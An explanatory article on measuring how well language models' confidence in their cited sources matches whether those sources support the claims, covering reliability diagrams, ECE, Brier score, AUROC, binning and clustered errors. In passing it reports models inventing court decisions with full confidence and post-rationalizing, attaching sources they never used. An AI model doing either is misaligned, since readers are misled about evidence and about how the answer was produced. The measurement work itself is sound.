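# Calibration of language models' confidence in the sources they cite

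## What does it mean for confidence in a citation to be calibrated?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a prediction is and how often such predictions are right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days to which she gives an 80% chance of rain. Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now often cite sources for their statements with links or numbered notes. Such a system is calibrated if its citations are correct as often as its confidence implies, which depends on what counts as a correct citation.

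Suppose a language model writes, "The Moon is on average 384,400 km from Earth," and links the sentence to an encyclopedia article on tides. A reader can ask whether the article exists, whether it is on the topic, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether the model used the article when it wrote the sentence or attached the link afterwards.

### Five questions with separate answers

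A fabricated citation is a citation to a source that does not exist. The best-known examples come from law. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites tests in which leading models invented court decisions and presented them with complete confidence.

The article on tides does exist, and it is about the Moon. It may still discuss the Moon's pull for several pages without once giving the distance, and then the citation is unsupported. The mismatch can also be much smaller than a missing fact. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) breaks the strength of a claim into five parts: the relation it asserts, its certainty, its scope, its date and its numerical precision. The claim should not exceed the source on any of them. If a source reports that older adults who took a drug had fewer falls, a sentence saying that the drug prevents falls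 goes too far on both relation and scope, although the source is squarely on the topic. (The paper's term for this is "force calibration", which concerns the strength of wording and involves no probabilities.)

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. An assistant may give the Moon's distance correctly but cite an article on tides that never mentions it. It may also write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false, and cite a travel guide that supports the claim. In *Confidence as Control*, a survey of how systems use confidence signals, Li, Zhou and colleagues rank the difference between "unsupported" and "false" among the most important conceptual corrections in research on answers from retrieved documents.

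A model can cite a source it didn't use, by writing a sentence from what it learned in training and then finding a similar passage to link to. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, named this post-rationalization. They call a citation "correct" if the source supports the statement and "faithful" only if the model relied on the source, and they found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found a lower rate, roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The two figures are not directly comparable, because 57% is the top of a range. Khan and Bhuyan also compared a base model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as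 the base model, one of them slightly more.

A model may state the Moon's distance and only afterwards find a page that supports it. The citation still helps a reader who wants to verify the distance, but it misleads one who wants to know why the model gave that figure.

### Calibration for a claim and its source

To measure calibration, a researcher needs two things for each case: a confidence score and a yes-or-no outcome. For citations the natural case is the claim–citation pair, one statement together with one source cited for it. A sentence with three links makes three pairs, each of which may deserve a different score. Write C for the system's confidence in a pair, from 0 to 1. Write S = 1 if the source, read on its own, supports the claim, and S = 0 if it does not. The system is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c that it uses,

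P(S = 1 | C = c) = c.

A system's confidence in its citations is calibrated if, among claim-source pairs given confidence c, the source supports the claim in a fraction c of them. If it gives 80% confidence to 100 pairs, the sources should support the claims in about 80 of them. If they do so in only 60, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The definition concerns groups of pairs and settles nothing about any single one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense illustrate this with a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. That model is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores give a reader no help in deciding which link to open. (Separating good cases from bad ones is a different property, discrimination, with its own measures.)

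Most calibration studies instead compare confidence with whether the answer is true. The two results can differ widely. In an invented example, a system attaches one source to each of 100 claims and gives 90% confidence every time.

| | Source supports the claim | Source does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 65 | 25 | 90 |
| Claim is false | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

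Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of a set of cited claims, and 90% of the claims are true but only 70% are supported by the sources cited. Its confidence is calibrated as a measure of truth but 20 points too high as a measure of support. Good calibration on question answering therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence in its citations is calibrated, and readers of such a result need to know whether the researchers scored truth or support.

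A study's definition of confidence does not always match what it tests. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) tests confidence that a claim is true, although it defines confidence in terms of the probability that evidence supports the claim. It splits each answer into short claims and scores them for correctness on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, two sets of general-knowledge questions, without checking whether a particular cited source supports them.

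Confidence that a claim is true may not be even a rough stand-in for confidence in its citation. Li and colleagues note that when a system has retrieved documents, high confidence in an answer may come from what the model learned in training, from the documents, or from an unresolved conflict between the two. For example, a model that learned the Moon's distance from Earth in training will assign that figure high confidence whatever page it cites.

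### Four places to read confidence

The most direct signal of a model's confidence is a stated number, such as "I am 80% sure". A researcher can ask for one on almost any task, even from a commercial model whose internals are closed, though the number shifts with the phrasing of the request. For citations, the request must also specify whether the number is the probability that the claim is true or the probability that the cited page supports it, because a well-informed model should often give different answers to the two.

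Models also express confidence through wording, such as "I think", "it is likely", or the absence of a hedge. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested such phrases in 13 models on 11 datasets. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used a phrase, rather than assuming that the phrase meant what it would from a person, and then tested whether that average held on new questions. They measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, so the results don't show whether the wording reflects a claim's truth or its support in a source. On questions from the same dataset, GPT-5's phrases were off by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other datasets, the error rose to 0.26. Models tended to rank the phrases in a similar order across tasks, but much of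 that similarity came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39.

Token probabilities are the third signal. The model assigns a probability to each token it generates, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

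where x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the passage. Long passages get tiny products, so researchers usually take the T-th root, which gives a typical probability per token. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a per-token value of about 0.71. The score reflects phrasing as well as fact, since an unusual way of putting a well-known truth is also improbable. It also requires access to the probabilities, which ordinary users do not have.

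The last signal is agreement among repeated samples. A researcher puts the same question to the model ten times, and if nine of the answers give 384,400 km, the claim scores 0.9. Abbasli and colleagues combine this score with a second one, which comes from token probabilities for open models and from stated confidence for closed ones:

confidence = α × agreement + (1 − α) × second score.

The weight α on agreement is tuned for each model. On TriviaQA the best value ranged from 0.3 for Mistral to 1.0 for GPT-4o, so no single weight suited every model. Agreement also fails to expose a firm misconception, because the model will repeat it in every sample. And samples that agree about the Moon's distance don't necessarily agree about the link. To measure agreement on the citation, a researcher would have to compare the sources the model attaches each time, and even then the model can attach the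 same poor source every time.

These four readings need not match. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless the reader knows which signal the researchers used and which outcome they compared it with.

### A link with no number beside it

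Of all this, most products show users only the wording, and developers see little more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, even for whether answers are true.

Google once supplied a score for the quantity defined above. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*, a reference page for programmers, describes a list of values between 0 and 1, one for each source attached to a passage, where a higher value means "a higher confidence that the reference supports the claim". The list has values for Gemini 2.0 and earlier models, but for Gemini 2.5 and later it is empty and Google tells programmers to ignore it.

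A citation given without a confidence number still implies that the cited page supports the claim, so one could score it as a confidence of 100%. The system in the table above, with 70 supported pairs out of 100, would then be overconfident by 30 points, and in general the overconfidence would equal the share of unsupported citations. This is probably too strict, since few readers take a link as a guarantee. They do take some assurance from it, though, and experiments would be needed to measure how much.

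### Retrieval and deep research agents

Systems produce citations in different ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents that resemble the user's question, and the model writes its answer with those documents in its input. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers on text generation with evidence. Among the approaches that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before writing, while 18% write first and then search for matching sources. Standard RAG does not produce citations by itself, so developers have to add a step that links statements to documents.

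A deep research agent searches in many steps, changing course as it reads, and then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI launched one in February 2025 and said in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that it would do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. Futurism reported at the time that OpenAI admitted the tool often failed to convey uncertainty. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends out several subagents to search in parallel and then combines their findings. After the research ends, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through the report and the documents to decide where citations belong. The system has read the documents by then, so this differs from citing pages it never used. But one component writes the sentence and another picks its source, so any confidence the first had in the claim does not automatically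 carry over to the citation.

### Do readers trust an answer more because it has citations?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this on 303 people from an online survey platform. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly assigned to see answers with no citations, one or five, and the citations were either "valid" or random. Valid links were the top Google results for the text of the answer. Random links came from other participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page on an unrelated topic. The researchers did not check whether the valid pages supported the answers, so the experiment varied the topic of the source but did not isolate the effect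 of support.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less than valid ones, or by about 0.13 points. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. The estimate points the same way, but the evidence for an effect of random citations is thin because the regression table gives no margin of error for the 0.13-point increase, and the analysis treats some 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave about ten.

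Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%, although 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations did it at least once. When they checked a random citation, average trust was 7.55, no higher than for answers without citations. Checking may have shown them that the citation didn't match the answer, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

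Li and Aral (2025) found a similar result in a larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, which showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 people representative of US adults. Reference links raised trust, and it made no difference whether they were valid, broken or hallucinated. The effect was statistically significant for only three of the nine search topics. Coloring passages by the model's confidence lowered trust, even in the version that marked high-confidence passages as well as doubtful ones. A company that wants people to trust its answers therefore has some reason to show links and omit the model's confidence.

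## How is calibration measured and drawn?

Suppose an assistant showed a confidence number beside each link, and a researcher read the sources to check the numbers. In the following invented batch of 100 citations, the assistant uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Citations | Supported | Support rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
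| 0.60 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The mean confidence is (50 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.835, while the support rate is 66 / 100 = 0.66. The system is therefore overconfident by 17.5 percentage points overall, provided that whoever read the sources judged them correctly. This gap is a crude summary because it would be zero for a system that was far too confident in half its citations and underconfident by the same amount in the rest.

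### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency, here the support rate, on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces these diagrams to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920.

The invented batch gives three points, at confidence 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, with support rates of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 respectively. All three lie below the diagonal, so the system is overconfident at every level it uses. They also rise from left to right, so citations with higher scores are more often supported. If the points formed a flat line, the score would carry no information about which citations are supported.

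Researchers often draw a bar chart under the plot to show how many citations each point represents. Here the bars would be 20, 30 and 50. The leftmost point is based on the fewest citations and is the least certain.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. The researcher sorts the citations into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and support rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving large bins more weight:

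ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |s̄_b − c̄_b|,

where N is the number of citations, n_b the number in bin b, c̄_b their mean confidence and s̄_b their support rate. With one bin for each of the three levels,

ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.175.

Here ECE equals the overall gap because all three points lie on the same side of the diagonal. When points lie on both sides, ECE is larger than the overall gap because it uses absolute values, which keep the gaps from cancelling.

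Studies of whether answers are true use the same formula, with "correct" in place of "supported".

### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence cᵢ and its outcome sᵢ, which is 1 for a supported citation and 0 for an unsupported one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − sᵢ)².

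At 0.95 confidence, a supported citation adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, while an unsupported one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 50 citations at that level add 9.125, the 30 at 0.80 add 8.4 and the 20 at 0.60 add 5.6. The Brier score is therefore 23.125 / 100, or about 0.231. A perfect score is 0, and a system that assigned 0.50 to every citation would score 0.25.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this score into meaningful parts. In the notation above, and with s̄ for the overall support rate,

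Brier score = Σ_b (n_b / N)(c̄_b − s̄_b)² − Σ_b (n_b / N)(s̄_b − s̄)² + s̄(1 − s̄).

Murphy's name for the first term is reliability, which is confusing because a low value is good. It is the average squared gap between confidence and support rate, 0.031 in the example. The second term, resolution, measures how far the support rates of the groups lie from the overall rate of 0.66. A high resolution is good, which is why the formula subtracts it. Here the groups have rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and the resolution is 0.024. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall support rate and is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. It is largest when half the citations are supported, and no choice of confidence scores can change it. Together,

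0.031 − 0.024 + 0.224 = 0.231.

### Ranking citations with AUROC

For a reader deciding which links to open, the order of the scores matters more than their exact values. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen supported citation has a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states that ties count as half.

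The batch has 66 supported and 34 unsupported citations, which make 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs. In 1,176 of them the supported citation has the higher score, in 356 it has the lower one, and in 712 the two are tied. So

AUROC = (1,176 + 712 / 2) / 2,244 ≈ 0.68.

An AUROC of 0.68 is better than the 0.5 expected by chance but far from perfect. AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, so halving every number in the batch would not change it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses it to compare signals of whether an answer is correct, since models' stated confidence is often badly scaled even when it puts answers in a sensible order.

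### The trouble with a constant score

Now suppose the developer throws away the three scores and gives every citation 0.66, the support rate of the batch.

| | Original scores | 0.66 for every citation |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.175 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.224 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The constant score does better on the first two measures, but it can't help a reader who has time to open only 20 of the links choose which ones to check. With the original scores, she could pick the 20 citations at 0.60 and find 12 of the 34 unsupported ones, compared with about seven if she had to pick at random.

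Murphy's decomposition explains why the constant has the better Brier score. The constant removes the miscalibration, which added 0.031 to the Brier score, and gives up the resolution, which subtracted only 0.024. Keeping the groups but lowering their scores to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 would beat both the constant and the original scores, with a Brier score of 0.200. The constant also benefits from hindsight, because nobody knows the support rate of a batch before checking it.

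Miscalibration has made a leading weather forecast score worse than a constant forecast. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) examines 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, whereas a constant forecast equal to the observed frequency of rain would have scored 0.244. Their information about which days would be wet lowered the score by 0.044, but miscalibration raised it by 0.066.

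A language model's confidence can also have low ECE while doing little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions, scoring the answers for truth. On the 842 questions for which they had every signal, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But its resolution was only half as large, 0.032 against 0.064, and its Brier score was worse. After calibration, the stated confidence almost always stayed below 0.50, close to the 28% of answers that were correct, so it behaved rather like the constant 0.66.

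Studies need to report both AUROC, which indicates whether confidence would help a reader decide what to check, and ECE, which indicates whether a stated confidence of 95% means close to 95% accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026), which concerns confidence in answers before and after reasoning, reports AUROC, ECE and the Brier score together for this reason.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

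The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks: a system gets the best score it can expect by reporting what it really believes. Suppose it believes that a source supports a claim with probability q, and reports r. With probability q the penalty will be (1 − r)², and otherwise it will be r². The expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only optimal one. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

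Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. Suppose a system's belief is q = 0.70. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.70 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and reporting 0.95 raises it to about 0.27. If the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.70, 0.32 for 0.95 and 0.30 for 1.00. Training a system on that penalty would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

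The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. For a stated confidence r, its penalty is −ln r if the citation is supported and −ln(1 − r) if it is unsupported, so a single unsupported citation given confidence 1 makes a system's total penalty infinite. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1 per citation. A third measure that Dimitriadis and colleagues discuss, the misclassification rate, depends only on whether each probability falls on the right side of 0.5. Reporting its true belief still minimizes a system's expected penalty under this measure, but a system that believes 0.70 has the same expected penalty if it reports 0.99.

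ECE does not reward honesty in this way, since a system can lower it by giving every citation a confidence equal to the average accuracy. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, a study of event forecasting, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that a lower ECE doesn't necessarily bring a lower Brier score. ECE is useful for diagnosing miscalibration but is a poor training target.

### The choice of bins

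In the invented batch, each confidence level can have its own bin. When a system uses many different values, the researcher must choose the bin boundaries, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose a different batch has 50 citations at 0.95, of which 40 are supported, and 50 at 0.75, of which 45 are supported. With ten bins of equal width, the two groups fall in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.15 between confidence and support rate, so ECE is 0.15. With two bins split at 0.50, all the citations fall in the upper bin, where mean confidence and support rate are both 0.85, so ECE is zero.

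The effect also appears in real data. Ghosh and colleagues also computed a confidence score from their models' internal activations, and its ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for another set of rain forecasts from Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three very different diagrams. The 10-bin diagram had a sharp upward spike near 0.25.

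Pooling different kinds of cases can also hide miscalibration, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.073 for accuracy across 1,065 pooled decisions, but 0.143 when ECE is calculated for each group and then averaged. Some of the increase may be noise, because smaller groups push ECE up. For citations, a natural check would be to calculate ECE separately for, say, legal sources and news articles.

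One simple repair is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of cases, so that no bin is nearly empty. The number of bins must still be chosen. CORP, a method from Dimitriadis and colleagues, chooses the bins from the data. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as confidence rises, and where the observed frequencies do fall, it merges neighboring groups until the fall disappears. If 14 of the 20 citations at 0.60 confidence in the invented batch were supported instead of 8, their support rate would be 0.70, higher than the 0.60 rate of the group at 0.80 confidence. CORP would merge the two groups, find 32 supported citations out of 50, and draw a flat line at 0.64. With the original numbers, CORP merges nothing and gives the same three points as before.

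CORP assumes that the observed frequency of an event never falls as the forecast probability rises, which is natural for weather forecasts but less secure for citations. A model may assign its highest confidence to well-known facts but cite poorly matched pages for them, so support could fall as confidence rises. A CORP diagram would show this reversal as a long flat stretch, so a researcher who found one would want to look at the unmerged groups as well.

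ECE can also change sharply when confidences barely change. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) demonstrates this with an example that carries over to citations. Suppose a system assigns a confidence of 0.50 to each of 100 citations and half are supported, so ECE is zero. Now suppose it assigns 0.501 to the supported citations and 0.499 to the others. If one bin ends and the next begins at 0.50, ECE rises to 0.499, even though the system now separates supported citations from unsupported ones perfectly.

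Smooth calibration error avoids such leaps. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, define it as

smCE = max over ψ of the average of ψ(C) × (S − C),

where C is confidence, S is the outcome, and ψ is a weight between −1 and 1 that may change only gradually with confidence: by at most 0.1, for instance, between 0.80 and 0.90. The measure looks for the weighting that exposes the most error. In the main example all the errors run in one direction, so a constant weight of −1 exposes everything and smCE is 0.175, the same as ECE. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501 the weight cannot change sign fast enough, and smCE is only 0.0005.

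This stability also means that smCE can be small when the scores are far off. In the batch where the citations at 0.75 did better than those at 0.95, smCE is 0.015, although every score is off by 0.15. Gopalan and colleagues show that even when smooth calibration error is small, people who act on the scores may do much better if the scores are first adjusted in a simple way.

SmoothECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran, comes with a diagram. It replaces bins with a moving average that gives more weight to nearby confidence values, and an algorithm chooses the width of the average. It is debatable how much this matters in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two gave similar values.

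### Small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated system will show some error in a small sample, just as ten tosses of a fair coin usually don't give exactly five heads. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. If the scores in the invented batch were exactly right, the ECE would average about 0.05 with 100 citations and about 0.015 with 1,000 in the same proportions. The observed ECE of 0.175 is well above both.

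Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating image classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and equal-mass bins reduced it. It also led to bad choices of recalibration method. For ten real classifiers, choosing by ordinary ECE gave the best of three methods only three times. Choosing by a version that uses equal-mass bins, and adds bins until the observed frequencies stop rising with confidence, gave the best method seven times.

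Another repair estimates the error due to chance and subtracts it. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the number of cases needed then grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to it. Going from four bins to 16 therefore doubles the data needed instead of quadrupling it.

A recent comparison of AI agents shows why such corrections matter. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had agents forecast 287 events, such as economic releases and elections. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had similar Brier scores, about 0.17 and 0.18, but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's ECE may therefore reflect little real miscalibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's is harder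 to explain by chance. These results are for event forecasts and do not directly measure calibration on citations.

Consistency bars show how much the observed frequencies could vary by chance if the system were calibrated. Jochen Bröcker and Leonard Smith proposed them for weather forecasts in 2007. The researcher draws a bar around each point on the diagonal, covering the range in which the observed frequency would usually fall. The 90% ranges for the invented batch are as follows.

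| Stated confidence | Citations | Supported, if calibrated | Supported, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 to 50 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 20 to 27 | 18 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 8 to 16 | 8 |

The first two groups fall outside their ranges. The third is at the edge of its range, even though its gap of 0.20 is as large as the second group's. With 20 citations, a gap of that size is weak evidence of overconfidence.

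Comparing several systems takes still more data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used Murphy's decomposition to compare five ways of organizing agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, testing each on 100 prediction-market questions. No pairwise difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

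### Confidence bunched near 1

Language models rarely use the whole confidence scale. When Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence from 0 to 100, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. The same models could also pass on a question. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. The models still passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more, so either they ignored the rules or they did not act on their stated confidence.

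When systems' confidence scores bunch near the same high value, ranking the systems by ECE mostly ranks them by support rate. If a system gives every citation a confidence of 0.95, its ECE is the difference between 0.95 and its support rate. A system with a support rate of 0.66 then has an ECE of 0.29, and one with a rate of 0.90 has an ECE of 0.05. The second system has better sources, but its scores are no better at separating good citations from bad ones, and both systems have an AUROC of 0.5.

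Equal-mass bins help if the scores crowded between 0.90 and 1.00 differ slightly, because they divide that region more finely. They don't help with exact ties, such as the half of the invented batch that scores exactly 0.95, because any boundary that split those citations would be arbitrary. When a system uses only a few values, it is better to give each value its own bin and report the number of cases in each.

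Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't necessarily teach a model to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three models on math problems and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers minus a Brier penalty for its confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. They explain that the model learns only from the confidence values it tries, and it rarely tries low ones. It shifted between a few values it already used often until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Here too, confidence was scored against whether the answer was correct, and the task did not involve citing sources.

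### Several citations from one answer

The calculations so far treat the 100 citations as independent. In practice they might come from ten answers with ten citations each. If the system misreads one long document, it may attach that document to several claims in the same answer, and all those citations will fail together. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands assume the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable.

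*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) discusses the same problem in reading tests for language models, where several questions are about the same passage. It recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly results within a group are correlated. Each group counts as one observation if its results are perfectly correlated, and the standard error is the same as without clustering if they are uncorrelated.

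A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, gives a feel for the size of the effect. The variance grows by a factor of

1 + ρ(n̄ − 1),

where n̄ is the average number of cases per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Suppose that ρ is 0.3 for the ten answers. The factor is then 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, and the 100 citations carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on the support rate of 0.66 grows from 9 percentage points to 18. Consistency bars need to be wider too, and the upward bias of ECE gets worse.

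A researcher can get error bars for ECE, the Brier score or AUROC with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. Each sample should be drawn from whole answers, with all their citations, instead of single citations. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for groups of related test items. In medical data, patients from the same hospital are related in a similar way, and *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) presents three ways to draw calibration curves that allow for this. These methods also show how much calibration varies between hospitals or, if applied to citations, between answers.

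None of these methods works well with very few groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of at least 50 groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that even clustered standard errors give unreliable intervals when data are scarce. An auditor who can check only 100 citations therefore learns more by spreading them across many answers. With the same correlation of 0.3, two citations from each of 50 answers give about as much information as 77 independent ones.

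## How is it decided whether a source supports a claim?

The calculations above assume that someone has marked whether each citation supports its claim. For a long answer, this takes four steps: splitting the answer into claims, pairing each claim with its citations, fetching the sources, and judging whether they support the claims. Choices at each step can change the support rate, and therefore the calibration curve, even if the model's answers and confidence stay the same.

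### Splitting and pairing

Suppose an assistant writes, "The Moon is 384,400 km away, orbits Earth in 27 days and formed 4.5 billion years ago," and links to a page that gives only the first two facts. A researcher who scores whole sentences records one unsupported citation, while one who splits the sentence into three claims records two as supported and one as unsupported. The model's confidence has to refer to the same unit the researcher scores, because a model that is 90% sure of each of three independent claims should be only 73% sure of all three together.

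Software usually splits answers into claims, and later checks can miss its mistakes. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, two law-trained annotators labeled the claims that the study's software had extracted. They never saw the claims it had dropped, so their labels could not reveal those omissions. Vague claims also make support harder to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a language-model judge agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 81% after the researchers left out one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

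Matching claims to sources is easy when each claim is followed by a single link. But in 64% of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues reviewed, a claim can have several citations, and a link at the end of a paragraph may apply to only the last sentence or to the whole paragraph.

### Fetching the source

A link can work without giving access to the full text of a source. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) counted a page as accessible if the server returned status code 200, which means that the request succeeded. A paywalled article can return the same code but show only an abstract. A corpus assembled for research can also lack full texts. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had the full text of 656 out of 1,062 documents, and only a title, abstract and snippet for the rest.

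Suppose 20 of 100 cited pages are unreadable and 56 of the other 80 support their claims. The support rate is 70% if the researcher leaves out the unreadable pages and 56% if she counts their claims as unsupported. The true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on how many of the unreadable pages support their claims. A model with a stated confidence of 70% could therefore be anywhere from 14 points overconfident to 6 points underconfident.

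Cutting long sources short causes a similar error. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that judging only the opening of a passage inflates the share of claims judged unsupported severalfold. They slide a 600-character window along the text in steps of 300 characters and accept the claim if any window supports it. This method can find evidence anywhere in the text, but it cannot combine two facts that are too far apart to fit in one window. Checking many windows also makes it more likely that the judge will wrongly accept a claim. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of windows and its errors were independent, it would wrongly accept about 40% of unsupportive sources that were 50 windows long.

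Truncation can also affect the model that writes the answer. When Chaganti showed a small model 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of cited claims that an automatic judge found supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, found that their software had cut off the passage containing the answer before it reached the model in 118 of 221 selected cases. A low support score may therefore reflect worse citations, if the writing model missed the evidence, or a measurement error, if only the judge missed it.

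### The "according to" test

Much current practice goes back to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Under its definition, a statement is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. The test does not assess whether the source is reliable or the statement is true.

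Before applying the test, one has to work out what the sentence means in context. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The statement to test is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. A source that gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968 passes, even though it never mentions his age, because a reader can calculate his age from the dates.

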